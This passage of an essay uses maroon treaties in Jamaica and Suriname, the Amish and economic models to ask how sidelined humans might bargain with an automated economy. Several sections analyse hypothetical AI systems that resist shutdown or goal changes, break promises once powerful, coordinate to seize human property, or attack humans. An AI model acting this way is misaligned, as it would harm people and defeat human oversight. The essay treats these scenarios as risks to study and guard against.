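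An enclave whose people own their fields can feed itself and refuse bad offers, but the same wage arithmetic limits how much its trade could protect it. Suppose 1,000 people each work ten hours a day for the outside economy. At $0.05 an hour, their work saves outsiders at most $500 a day, or $182,500 a year, even if they charge nothing. If they live on 5,000 acres, that is $36.50 an acre per year, and ordinary American cropland rents for several times as much. Apart from the cost of an attack, anyone who could earn more than $36.50 an acre from the land would do better by taking it.

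### Restrepo's model

The wage example fixes the machine's price, but in a real economy that price would depend on what else the machine could do. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out how wages would behave in that case. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes it possible to do every kind of valuable work with enough computing power, or "compute", and that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

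Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which can stay at a fixed level. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while arts and crafts are probably supplementary. In the model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, but some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

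This is consistent with comparative advantage. If machines are relatively best at research, for example, people might do all the farming at first. But the number of people is roughly fixed while compute keeps growing, so farming would soon hold back everything else, and the economy would need machines to farm too. The cost of those machines would then set the value of human farm work.

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo shows that total output approaches

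$$Y = A\,(Q + k_1n_1 + k_2n_2 + \cdots).$$

Here $Q$ is the supply of compute and $A$ is the output that one more unit of it produces. There are $n_1$ people with one skill, $n_2$ with another, and so on, and $k$ is the compute needed to replace one person with that skill in the hardest task they do. People and machines now simply add to one another. A worker contributes as much as $k$ extra units of compute would, so the wage is

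$$w = A \times k.$$

Wages stay above zero because a worker saves some compute, which always has other uses. But a wage can't exceed the cost of the compute that could replace the worker. People who do supplementary work that machines have not taken over earn less than this cost, since otherwise somebody would automate the work.

As compute grows, wages stop growing with the economy and labour's share of income falls towards zero, with almost all income eventually going to whoever owns the compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ operations a second and that the economy's computers could eventually perform $10^{54}$. At the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would supply less than one part in $10^{26}$ of the total.

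A tiny share of an enormous economy could still provide a good living. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. The proof imagines moving a small, representative group of workers to something very like an enclave, a zone without AGI where they produce exactly as people did before. If markets are efficient, this move cannot raise total output, so the workers must have been contributing at least as much outside the zone as they do inside it. Because people in the model earn what they contribute, average wages outside must be at least as high as they were before AGI.

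The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone would also have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that the reasoning would then fail, but expects the damage to be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both. Even if it did not, the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. That is reassuring for landowners, but someone without land could become poorer even as the total rose.

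Restrepo's result also applies to workers as a group, and individuals could do much worse. If a shortage of compute limits automation, machines take over tasks gradually and workers have time to move to others. But if the limit is know-how, a breakthrough can make a skill cheap to replace almost at once. Workers who had earned a high wage because their skill was still scarce would then see that wage drop suddenly.

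### Could wages fall below the cost of living?

A more pessimistic argument treats AI as a huge increase in the number of workers. Suppose output depends on technology, land and the number of workers, human and artificial, as follows:

$$Y = Z \times \text{land}^{1/3} \times \text{workers}^{2/3}.$$

The wage equals the output that one more worker adds, which is

$$w = \tfrac{2}{3}\,Z \times \left(\frac{\text{land}}{\text{workers}}\right)^{1/3}.$$

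If the number of workers rises a thousandfold and the land stays the same, wages fall to a tenth. Technology, $Z$, would have to become ten times more productive to keep wages level. Artificial workers need only electricity and upkeep, so their owners could profitably add more of them long after wages had fallen below the cost of feeding a person.

The main difference from Restrepo's model is that land is fixed. Crowding never drives the wage to zero if compute can expand everything production needs, but if an essential input such as land is fixed, the wage depends on whether technology improves faster than the number of machines grows. Pessimists expect technology to reach a limit eventually, though nobody knows how productive it would be by then.

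One objection is that AI should count as capital, like a lorry or a power loom, rather than as labour. Earlier machines replaced many workers, but wages rose because people still had to operate the machines, and cheaper goods created demand for other work. That history is less reassuring if AI can operate the machines and do the new jobs as well, because being replaceable would limit how much people's work is worth.

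How close AI is to replacing people varies greatly between jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced one measure, which is how often AI agents given real freelance projects that people had done for pay produce work at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared, but newer agents have done much better.

The index covers only remote computer work, so it is little guide to jobs such as nursing or plumbing. It also leaves out the price of the machine's work, which matters as much as quality in the wage example. Clients may not know in advance which projects an agent will get wrong, and somebody still has to check them. The economy clearly still needs human labour, but agents are quickly closing the gap with people in remote computer work.

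### Income without useful work

Low wages would matter less to people who had other income. Someone whose share of a data centre paid $2 a day could buy the food in the wage example without working. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land or natural wealth, and distributing the income from it. This would give people a stake before they lost their bargaining power as workers.

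Governments could also give people money. Giving eight billion people $2 a day would cost about $5.8 trillion a year, less than 6 per cent of the world's current economic output of more than $100 trillion. If the economy grew tenfold and food prices did not rise, the cost would be well under 1 per cent. Even modest charity could therefore prevent mass starvation. The harder problem is whether those in control would keep paying people they did not need.

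Both kinds of income would make an enclave dependent on outsiders. A maroon village with its own fields could survive a blockade for a while, but an enclave that lived on dividends could lose its income as soon as outsiders stopped recognising its shares. Using the money early to buy land and tools would be safer.

People may also pay extra for human work. A diner may want a human waiter, and a collector may want a painting by a person. Restrepo doubts that this would let wages rise above the ceiling. He argues that few parents would refuse a far better machine doctor for their sick child just because it lacked the human touch, and that with enough compute, the machine could make up for whatever it lacked.

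That seems right for medicine, where people mainly want the patient to recover. It is less convincing when customers are paying partly for the work to be done by a human. More compute can't turn a machine-made quilt into one sewn by somebody's neighbour, so human-made goods like this could sell for well above the cost of a perfect copy.

An enclave could sell human work only to buyers who want it and have money to pay for it. A few rich owners of AI might support many cooks, musicians and furniture makers, but an economy with no human owners might have no such customers. Even with rich customers, the enclave's income would depend on fashion, which is a rather weak basis for a community meant to last for generations.

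### Could people simply trade among themselves?

If an automated economy had no use for anything people made, people could still make things for each other. Nearby machines would not make their fields less fertile or their carpenters less skilled. In principle, a large enough group with its own land, energy and tools could live about as well as people do now.

*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, an online essay, predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans, would separate from the human economy by itself. It would want resources that humans do not value and would move to places such as asteroids, the deep ocean or orbit. People would go back to farming, crafts and caring for one another, and their descendants might feel as if ASI had never happened. The essay argues that trying to force ASI to stay part of the human economy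 would be dangerous, because it would then have to compete for the things people need.

Readers of the essay objected that Earth's resources are easier to reach for a system that starts on Earth, and that a developing ASI might block out the sun for several years to get more energy and only later learn how to do without Earth. The author replied that Earth has only about 0.0003 per cent of the solar system's mass and energy, so people would only need to make it slightly harder to exploit than everything else. But the author conceded that the transition would be extremely dangerous, and that separation would fail if an early ASI ran short of resources. The essay gives no strong reason to think that ASI would want different things than people do, and the rest of its argument depends on that.

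Even with peaceful neighbours, members of a separate economy would be tempted by cheap goods from outside. If outsiders wanted nothing the members made, the members would soon run out of money and have only land left to sell. Each family might gain by selling its farm and living on the proceeds, but each sale would shrink the community. The community would therefore need to hold land in common or stop members from selling it to outsiders.

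Even a separate economy of several million people would struggle to make advanced computer chips or the full range of medicines. The people of Sayers's island lived with far less, but few people today would choose to.

### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian people in North America who restrict their use of modern technology, are the usual example of a separate economy. Each church community decides which devices its members may use, and members who break the rules risk losing their place in the church. That risk gives the rules much more force than a general preference for buying local goods. The Amish are good evidence that a group can refuse useful technology for a long time.

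The Amish case is much weaker evidence for an economy closed to outsiders. There are roughly 400,000 Amish, and their number doubles about every twenty years because families are large and most children stay. They have no territory reserved for them, so they buy land at market prices. In crowded areas such as Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, many young families cannot afford a farm, so they move somewhere cheaper or take up another trade.

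The Amish pay for land partly by selling furniture, food, building work and much else to outsiders. Michigan Public (2013) reported that they were adopting technology faster, partly because more of them were running businesses instead of farming. A deli owner in Lancaster County kept his accounts with pencil and paper but said he would love to have accounting software.

These customers get their money from jobs, investments or pensions. If AI took the jobs, many of them would have less to spend, and machines might undercut Amish builders and furniture makers. The Amish could still feed themselves on the land they already owned, but would find it harder to buy farms for their children. An enclave with a stable population would need to buy less land.

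The Amish also rely on a state that enforces their property rights and makes exceptions for them. Federal law exempts self-employed Amish from Social Security taxes, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school after the eighth grade. But CBN News' *Amish Man Reportedly Jailed Over Electronic Permit* (2026) described a dispute in Minnesota in which critics accused a county of criminalising "being Amish". As more government services go online, the Amish may find it harder to follow rules written without them in mind.

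Some Amish people already use AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, drawing on a 2026 article by the journalist Erik German, describes a 21-year-old in Holmes County, Ohio, whose church bans smartphones. He called ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, from a flip phone to research an excavating machine that his employer wanted to buy. Others used AI to improve emails to clients, review contracts or track production.

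Marcus Yoder of the local Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have web access, and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. That would be at most 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000.

Most of the uses of AI that Amish America describes are for business. A firm that sells to outsiders competes with firms that use AI, so it has a reason to adopt AI even if its owner would rather not. Amish communities could avoid much of this pressure by selling less to outsiders, but those sales help pay for their land.

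## Treaties and why they held or broke

In March 1739 the colonial government of Jamaica and Cudjoe, the leader of the western maroons, agreed that hostilities between them would cease "for ever". The peace lasted 56 years, until war broke out between the government and Cudjoe's community, Trelawny Town. The people of Trelawny Town surrendered on a promise that they could stay in Jamaica, but the government then deported most of them to Canada.

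### What Cudjoe's treaty gave each side

The maroons gained their freedom, including those who had joined them in the previous two years, unless these newcomers chose to return to their owners. Governor Edward Trelawny had at first refused to free anyone who had run away from a master, but Cudjoe held out. Sivapragasam found that Cudjoe also insisted that the colony's negotiator, John Guthrie, stay peacefully with the maroons for ten days while they waited for the governor's answer.

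The treaty gave the maroons 1,500 acres for themselves and their descendants. They could grow coffee, cocoa, ginger, tobacco and cotton, raise livestock, and sell the produce to colonists with a magistrate's licence. They could hunt anywhere at least three miles from a colonist's settlement. Cudjoe and later chiefs could punish crimes among their own people, but had to send anyone they thought deserved death to a colonial court. A maroon injured by a white person could ask a magistrate for justice.

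In return, the maroons had to send back future runaways for a reward, fight other rebels, and serve under the governor's command if the island was invaded. They had to hand over any maroon who harmed a white person. They also agreed to clear roads from their town to the neighbouring parishes and to let two white men chosen by the governor live among them. Cudjoe would command for life, and four named men would succeed him in turn. After that, the governor would appoint the chief.

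The 1739 treaty would shift power towards the colony even if both sides kept every article. The maroons got their freedom and land at once, but some of the colony's gains would grow with time. A road, once built, would make the town easier to attack. The right to appoint chiefs had no practical use in 1739 but could matter a great deal to a later governor.

Even after the government made peace, planters might still seize maroons they claimed to own. In the act confirming the treaty, the Assembly, the settlers' elected legislature, therefore set a £500 fine for anyone who seized or disturbed the maroons, with half going to whoever reported the offence. The same act paid owners £40 for each enslaved man it freed for guiding colonial troops. If a kidnapped maroon was worth the same amount, kidnapping made financial sense only when the chance of having to pay the fine was below about 8 per cent.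 But the protection lasted only until the maroons committed a "manifest breach" of the treaty, and the colonists' courts would decide whether they had.

### The treaties with Quao and in Suriname

Quao, a leader of the eastern maroons, made peace soon afterwards. The text of his treaty is dated 23 June 1739, though Sivapragasam places it in 1740. The colony could demand more of Quao because it was already at peace with the western maroons.

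| Term | Cudjoe | Quao |
|---|---|---|
| Recent runaways | Could stay if they wished | Had to go back if they had joined within three years |
| Land | 1,500 acres | "A certain quantity" |
| Sugar cane | Not among the listed crops | Forbidden |
| Selling goods | Licence from a magistrate | Ticket from a white resident of the town |
| A wild hog that both maroons and colonists were hunting | Shared equally | Went to the colonists |
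| Help from the colony | None promised | White troops if a larger band of rebels attacked |

Members of the Assembly said that Quao's terms were better for the colony. The eastern maroons had done most of the fighting in the 1730s, so the order of the negotiations probably explains their weaker treaty better than their strength does. Enclaves that bargained one at a time with an automated economy could have the same problem, because each separate peace would leave the remaining enclaves more exposed.

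Suriname's colonists made peace with the Ndyuka maroons in 1760 and the Saamaka in 1762. As in Jamaica, the maroons kept their freedom and territory and agreed to return new runaways. But the Dutch also promised regular gifts, including cloth, tools and gunpowder, whereas Jamaica's maroons received money mainly for services such as catching runaways.

Regular gifts can make a promise of peace easier to trust, because each delivery is a sign that the other side still wants peace. If one fails to arrive, the maroons have lost only that delivery and can start raiding again. The arrangement could still fail through bad luck. An earlier peace with the Saamaka, in 1749, collapsed after a rival maroon leader ambushed the party bringing the gifts. The leader who had made the agreement received nothing and concluded that the colonists had deceived him, and the fighting went on for more than a decade.

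### Why the Jamaican peace lasted so long

Both sides had good reasons to keep the Jamaican treaties. Planters could settle land that had been too dangerous to farm, and the colony got a force that knew the mountains. The maroons could farm without soldiers burning their crops. Most dealings under the treaties were small, such as a ten-shilling reward for a runaway, so a dispute over one payment did not threaten the peace. The Assembly often paid late, and the maroons complained for decades without going to war.

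Disputes over land were more serious. When planters and maroons claimed the same ground, the Assembly usually bought it from the planter and gave it to the maroons. Sivapragasam argues that the Assembly did this for the other towns but not for Trelawny Town, and that this failure was the main cause of the war in 1795.

Trelawny Town increasingly needed land. Its population grew from 276 around the time of the treaty to 655 in 1795, so its 1,500 acres provided about 2.3 acres a person instead of 5.4. Planters were moving in at the same time, and the mountains in the south of St James parish went from 10 settlements in 1776 to about 60 in 1790. In 1792 the town asked for more land, saying its soil was exhausted. Samuel Vaughan, an Assembly member whose estate bordered the town, recommended that the Assembly refuse, and it did.

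Vaughan also helped to remove the town's superintendents, the white officials who lived with or near the maroons and dealt with the government for them. John James and his son had held the post since 1767 and had settled quarrels under the treaty, and the maroons respected them. The treaty did not change, but their replacement, Thomas Craskell, had neither their experience nor their standing in the town.

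### The Second Maroon War

In July 1795 a magistrate had two Trelawny Town men flogged for killing a planter's pigs. The town was furious because the flogging was carried out by runaways whom the maroons had caught. The maroons threw out Craskell, their superintendent, asked for his predecessor James back and renewed their demand for land.

Many local planters wanted to compromise. Vaughan was ready to sell the maroons some of his own land, and Craskell offered to resign. But the new governor, the Earl of Balcarres, believed French agents were behind the unrest. Enslaved people in the nearby French colony of Saint-Domingue had revolted in 1791, and Balcarres feared the same in Jamaica. Sivapragasam found no good evidence that the French had influenced Trelawny Town.

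Six of the town's captains set out to discuss their grievances with the governor, who had them arrested. Another 37 people, including the town's leader, Montague James, went to Montego Bay to seek peace, and the authorities imprisoned them too. Two of the captains went back with a message urging surrender, but instead told the town how badly the colonists had treated them. The maroons then burned their own houses and retreated into the hills.

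The maroons killed 65 soldiers in the first two weeks, and hundreds of enslaved people ran away to fight beside them. Sivapragasam estimates from population records that only about 16 of the town's own people died in the whole war. But George Walpole, the British commander, cut them off from water, destroyed their crops, and then brought in the Cuban dogs. The maroons were also short of ammunition. During the earlier war they had bought it from sympathetic traders, but during the long peace they had come to rely on the colonial government for it, which left them less able to fight for their treaty.

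Just before Christmas, Walpole swore to Montague James that the government would not send the maroons off the island. The maroons were to ask the king's forgiveness, give up the runaways who had joined them, and settle elsewhere in Jamaica. On 28 December, Balcarres added that everyone had to surrender by 1 January. Only three men and two boys surrendered in time. Others were suspicious of the offer, and some had sick relatives to bring. By mid-February the authorities held more than 500 people.

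Balcarres used the missed deadline to set the promise aside. The Assembly voted 21 to 13 for deportation, and the governor sent the ships to Nova Scotia without waiting for London's approval. The town had 655 people before the war, and subtracting the war dead and the up to 58 people who stayed in Jamaica leaves about 580 deportees. Seventeen died on the voyage and 19 in the first winter. The survivors later moved to Sierra Leone. Walpole turned down a ceremonial sword from the Assembly, resigned, and protested in Parliament without success.

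The colony sold 1,200 acres of Trelawny Town for £1,067 10s, while one nineteenth-century historian put the cost of the war at about £500,000. Buying more land for the maroons would have been far cheaper. A government that knew what fighting would cost is therefore unlikely to have gone to war to seize the land. Balcarres seems to have overestimated the danger of leaving the town alone and underestimated how well the maroons could fight.

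The other towns kept their treaties. Accompong, the other western town, fought for the colony, and most eastern maroons stayed neutral. Balcarres still planned to invite warriors from neutral Moore Town, in the east, to Kingston and deport them as well, but they left before he could.

No second treaty restored Trelawny Town's rights after this war, though some accounts say that one reaffirmed the first. The claim may come from confusing Walpole's terms of December 1795, which the governor refused to honour, with an oath of allegiance that the eastern maroons swore on their knees in March 1796. The oath confirmed their loyalty to the king and did not replace their old treaty. In 1798 the Assembly nevertheless banned them from using firearms.

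### The commitment problem

Walpole apparently meant what he swore, but the promise was worth little once the maroons had given up their weapons. This is an example of the commitment problem that Fearon described. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how the problem can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid:

1. Two sides share a stream of benefits, such as a country's yearly output. One is strong now but expects to become weak.
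2. The strong side could use force now to secure a large share for years to come. To prevent this, the rising side has to offer it at least as much.
3. If that is more than the rising side can hand over today, it has to promise the rest for later.
4. Once its power has grown, the rising side may do better by breaking the promise. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, it will certainly want to.
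5. The declining side can see this coming, so it uses force while it still can.

Suppose humans and AI systems have 100 units of output to share this year and 100 next year. A conflict this year would decide who gets both years' output but destroy a fifth of it, leaving 160. If humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning now, fighting is worth an expected 128 units to them. To match that, the AI systems can hand over at most 100 this year, so they must promise another 28 from next year's output.

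If humans will have only a 10 per cent chance of winning by then, fighting next year would leave 80 units and be worth 8 to them, so the AI systems would have no reason to give them more than 8. The best peace that humans can count on is then worth 108, which is less than they would get by fighting now. If their chance next year were at least 35 per cent, they could make the AI systems give them 28 and would not need to fight. The danger depends on how fast the balance of power changes as well as how far it changes.

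Using force could mean shutting down data centres or halting AI development rather than waging war. It could also mean taxing the owners of AI heavily or taking a public share of their companies, since a few human owners could break their promises as easily as machines could. All these options require people to act together while they still have the power to do so, which is hard because countries and companies expect to gain from AI at one another's expense.

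Cudjoe probably accepted a treaty that would weaken his side because his people were starving and he could gain nothing better by fighting on. A weak side with no good alternative may accept a promise it cannot enforce. Sidelined humans who waited too long to bargain would be in the same position.

Powell applies the same reasoning to bargaining over things that change future bargaining power. The roads in Cudjoe's treaty were a concession of this kind, and so was the later reliance on colonial gunpowder. An enclave could make a similar mistake by accepting free electricity or medical care from an automated economy and letting its own power plants and clinics decay.

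The problem would also be smaller if AI systems gained power slowly, because each side could make a small concession, see whether the other kept its word, and then make another. People might also build AI systems that wanted to keep their promises, whereas no one could design a colonial governor's motives. That would be the best solution if it worked, but nobody yet knows how to check reliably that a system's motives are what they seem and will stay that way as it becomes more capable.

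### Would AI systems respect human property?

One reason for optimism is that AI systems might respect human property to protect the rules they need for trading with one another. If a group of systems took property from humans, it would show that a strong enough group can take from a weaker one, and its members could later lose their own property the same way. If human property were respected, people could live on the returns from shares or land, as retired people do.

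A rough calculation shows why this could work. If humans owned 1 per cent of all property, AI systems that seized it and divided it up would each increase their holdings by about 1 per cent. A system would lose on average if the seizure raised its own chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. As the economy grew and the human share shrank, even a slight risk would make the seizure a bad idea.

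The usual reply is that AI systems could coordinate to leave humans out of the rules. They could do this without open theft by taxing land at the value of its most productive use. A person whose flat could hold several hundred racks of computers would then owe more than they could ever pay. Young people have reasons not to do this to the old, since they care about their parents and expect to retire themselves. AI systems might have no such reasons, and they might find it easier than people do to agree on a plan.

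Jamaica's planters had firm property rights among themselves, but those rights did not protect the maroons. They included the right to own people, and the act that confirmed Cudjoe's treaty had to protect the maroons from colonists who had, in its words, "a right of property" in them. When the colony later declared Trelawny Town's land forfeit, white landowners had little reason to fear losing theirs, because race divided the people who had full legal protection from those who did not.

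Much therefore depends on whether AI systems would see a clear line between humans and themselves. A rule that humans cannot own land would not threaten any AI system. But if owners who produced too little lost their land, any system that expected newer ones to overtake it would have a reason to object. Humans would be safest if many AI systems held property on the same legal terms, because an attack on one kind of owner would then threaten the others. Even then, the AI systems could change the terms later if they could quickly agree on new ones.

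### Legal rights for AI systems

Some legal scholars would start from the other direction and give rights to AI systems while humans still make the laws. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, consider AI systems that are capable, plan ahead and want things that people do not want them to want. Under present law such a system is a company's property, and the company has every reason to shut it down or change its goals. The system has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act against it. They represent the situation with these payoffs:

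| | AI systems leave humans alone | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AI systems alone | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 | 1,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Attacking brings a side 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other attacks.

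A promise not to attack does not help, because an attacker who broke it and won would leave nobody able to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right would burden humans, who could withdraw it whenever it became inconvenient, so AI systems would have little reason to trust it. It might also fail to change the outcome. If a one-sided attack brought a payoff of 3,999 instead of 5,000, any concession large enough to make AI systems prefer obedience would leave humans no better off than if they left the systems alone.

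They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue over harm. People could then give a system computing power in exchange for a new medicine, for example, and both sides would gain from each trade. Neither side would have to trust the other with everything at once. The prospect of many more trades would make peace more valuable. With the payoffs above, peace becomes better than a surprise attack once future trade is worth more than 2,000 to each side.

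Trade on this scale would not guarantee peace. A side that expects an attack still does best by attacking, so each has to believe the other will cooperate. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights could itself help by showing that people intended to trade rather than fight.

The Jamaican peace had something of this structure, with one large promise supported by many small payments and sales. It also shows a weakness in the idea, because the colony could break with Trelawny Town and still get help from Accompong. AI systems that traded with millions of people could likewise lose any one enclave and keep most of the benefits of trade.

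A larger difficulty is that the plan depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labor could keep its value for a long time, because an AI system short of computer chips might still pay people to do work that would otherwise use up computing time. They accept that this incentive would disappear if the scarce resource were something people also need to live, such as energy, or if an AI system became powerful enough to win a conflict with almost no losses. Future trade with humans who are already sidelined is, by definition, worth almost nothing. Legal rights for AI might help people get through the transition safely, but they would protect people much less afterwards.

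The rights could also make matters worse by letting an AI system save up the resources to become that powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system dangerous enough for the rights to matter would otherwise be likely to attack anyway. They would make the rights conditional on AI systems not using their wealth to become more dangerous, and would not grant rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying. The reply depends heavily on conflict being nearly certain without the rights. If people could control such systems by other means, giving the systems property would be much riskier by comparison.

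### Who could enforce a settlement?

Ordinary courts can enforce a bargain when the party that breaks it is weaker than the state. Jamaica's supreme court could fine a planter £500 for seizing a maroon, and the threat probably deterred some people. That threat did not protect Trelawny Town when the governor and the Assembly together broke a promise to it.

A court also has to know whom to hold responsible. Cudjoe's treaty named the leaders it bound and their order of succession. This is harder with an AI system, which can copy itself, merge with others or disappear. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property and sign contracts, using a secure digital certificate to prove that an action was its own. If it broke an agreement, a court could take its assets,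 including the computing power its AI managers needed for their goals.

That would help by giving an enclave somebody to sue, but the court would still need the power to collect. If machines ran the police and kept the property registers, enforcing a judgment against the most powerful AI systems would depend on other machines. The human owners might not help either, since they would profit if their company avoided paying.

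An outside authority can sometimes restrain a government. In 2007 the Saamaka won a case against Suriname in an international court. Britain could have overruled Jamaica's Assembly and reversed the deportation, but Henry Dundas, the secretary for war, backed the governor. An automated economy that covered the whole world might have no authority above it. If it consisted of rival blocs, one might guarantee an enclave's treaty with another, but only while that served its interests.

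When nobody else will enforce a promise, the weaker side needs a way to make the stronger side lose something by breaking it. Guthrie's ten days among the maroons gave Cudjoe some security, because the colony would have put its own negotiator at risk by attacking. Holding an AI system hostage would achieve little if another copy were running elsewhere. Machinery that was slow and costly to replace would be better collateral, and a treaty might place some of it on an enclave's land. The enclave would have to be able to destroy the machinery before anyone could take it back.

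## Co-optation of the community by the stronger side

Under the treaties, Jamaica's maroons hunted runaways and fought slave revolts for the colony. This is co-optation, in which a stronger power turns a community, or its leaders, into agents of its own order.

A co-opted community keeps its name and much of its way of life but does the stronger side's work, often under leaders the stronger side has chosen. Co-optation differs from trade, alliance and assimilation, though they can overlap. A maroon who sold tobacco to a planter was trading, and could stop if the price was poor. Allies fight a common enemy under their own commanders. Maroons who assimilated would have ceased to be a separate people.

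Cudjoe's early dealings with the colony were closer to an alliance. In 1742 some of the western maroons joined a slave rebellion. Cudjoe crushed it and handed the captives to the colonial authorities, who spared two of the maroons and sent them home. Sivapragasam reports that Cudjoe then hanged both men. He was helping the colony but also protecting his own authority, and he still decided how to punish his people.

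### How the colony took control of the towns

The first white officials in the maroon towns had little power. One at Crawford's Town, in the east, earned £25 a year in the early 1750s. Quao's treaty had named his successors, but by about 1746 the colony was backing a different captain, Edward Crawford, while Quao was still alive. In 1754 Quao's supporters killed Crawford, burned much of the town and detained three white men. Lieutenant Ross, a former superintendent, defeated them with the help of maroons from three towns, including 23 from Crawford's Town. The Assembly then passed a law giving a single superintendent authority over each town.

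Stronger leaders kept control for longer. When Cudjoe died in 1764, Accompong, his successor under the treaty, took Cudjoe's badge of office. Governor Roger Hope Elletson had the badge taken back and given to a man named Lewis, and also chose Lewis's lieutenants. In Moore Town, where Nanny had been a leader, women lost their share in the leadership once the superintendent took over.

Much of the superintendents' power came from money. They paid maroons for fighting, hunting and building roads, and issued the tickets that let them sell produce elsewhere. Maroon captains had no comparable income to hand out. By the 1770s, the superintendent of Trelawny Town earned £300 a year.

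The colony also gave presents to the leaders it most needed to please. It freed Molly, a relative of Cudjoe, and Governor Trelawny paid £80 for Tom, Accompong's son, as a gift to Accompong. The colony could give these presents only because it allowed people to own the leaders' relatives.

Co-optation also brought some protection from colonial justice. In 1774 the authorities accused Sam Grant, a maroon from Charles Town, of killing a white ship's captain. A superintendent persuaded the people of Moore Town to give Grant up, while an admiral sent ships to a nearby port in case they rebelled. A colonial court acquitted Grant, who later became the leading maroon officer in Charles Town. Sivapragasam suspects the court wanted to keep the peace, and doubts that an enslaved or free Black man outside the maroon towns would have escaped execution.

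### Paying for runaways

The reward for a returned runaway began at ten shillings, and by the 1760s the Assembly was offering £3. Until 1760 the slave's owner was supposed to pay, but owners often paid late or not at all. There are few records of maroons hunting runaways in those years.

Maroons could also claim a reward for a dead runaway by bringing in a pair of ears. Planters wanted their workers back alive, so the Assembly added "mile-money", which paid a shilling a mile for the first five miles and sixpence a mile after that. Bringing a captive 20 miles earned 12s 6d on top of a basic reward of 40 to 50 shillings.

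After 1760, parish jailers paid the hunters and tried to recover the money from owners, but soon fell into debt. The Assembly took over in the mid-1770s and usually set aside £500 a year, but its paperwork was also slow. In 1785 the superintendent of Scott's Hall, another eastern town, reported that the maroons refused to pursue anyone until they received cash for the previous hunt.

At £3 each, the colony's £500 budget would cover about 167 captures a year. Near the end of slavery, planters classed about 1 per cent of enslaved people, or up to 3,000, as long-term runaways. The figures come from different periods, but they suggest the maroons caught only a small share of those who escaped.

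### Tacky's Revolt

In 1760 a man named Tacky led a rebellion of more than a thousand enslaved people in the parish of St Mary. About 60 white people and hundreds of Black people died, and the colony executed or deported hundreds more. Governor Henry Moore ordered eastern maroons to attack the rebels from one side and western maroons from the other.

Both groups used the emergency to demand money the colony already owed them. The Scott's Hall maroons refused to march until somebody took up a collection for them. They then fought effectively, and one of their officers, Davy, chased Tacky and shot him dead while both were running. The Assembly did not finish paying the maroons for their part in the war until the 1780s.

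AAIHS's *Freedom as Marronage as Anti-capitalism* quotes a less flattering account from 1796, in which a party of maroons wandered in the woods for a day or two and returned with ears cut from people who were already dead. The article treats this as evidence that maroons complied with the treaty only when it suited them. Sivapragasam doubts the story because Bryan Edwards, the planter who told it, was a teenager in 1760 and wrote 36 years later, when he was defending Jamaica's planters in Parliament. Even if the story is true of one party, other maroons clearly did fight.

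Before the revolt, officials had described the treaty communities with phrases such as "rebellious negroes who submitted to terms." The word "maroon" first appeared in the Assembly's records in 1760, when the colony needed to distinguish its helpers from the rebels.

### Accompong and Trelawny Town

Accompong took the government's side in the war of 1795–96, although it was the nearest maroon town to Trelawny Town and some families had members in both. Its people taught British soldiers to track in the forest. When Chambers, an Accompong captain, went to urge Trelawny Town to surrender, a Trelawny captain shot and beheaded him. Two other Accompong men died in an ambush after a British colonel ignored their advice to turn back.

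The colony paid Accompong's fighters weekly wages and compensated the families of the two men. Accompong also gained from the removal of a competitor, since both towns had hunted runaways in the west. After the war it had the western work to itself, and for several years the Assembly also gave it the eastern work, which the eastern towns lost as punishment for being slow to support the government.

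Accompong earned several years of extra income by helping to remove Trelawny Town, but it had only 33 men able to bear arms, far too few to police the island's forests. The Assembly began hiring eastern maroons again in 1804. Trelawny Town's strength had made the colony careful with all the maroon towns. With it gone, the colony had less reason to please those that remained, and in the nineteenth century it began to side with planters in disputes over maroon land.

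### The Aluku wars in Suriname

Suriname's colonists recruited individual slaves as well as whole communities. The treaties of the 1760s left out the Aluku, a newer maroon group that lived in swamps near the plantations and whose best-known leader was Boni. In 1772 the colony bought about 300 enslaved men from their owners and promised them freedom, pay and a plot of land if they fought. These Black Rangers coped with the swamps much better than European soldiers, and in the same year helped capture Boekoe, the main Aluku fort.

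After several more years of war, the Aluku crossed the Marowijne River into French Guiana. This brought them close to the Ndyuka, who had made peace with the Dutch in 1760. The Dutch pressed the Ndyuka to turn against the Aluku, and the two groups also had their own quarrels. Ndyuka fighters killed Boni in 1793. The Aluku survived, and their descendants still live along the river.

The rangers and the Ndyuka had different reasons to fight. A ranger received his freedom from the colony and would probably have lost it by changing sides. The Ndyuka already had their freedom and territory, so their part in the war looks more like an alliance, though it suited the Dutch very well.

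### The dispute over collaboration

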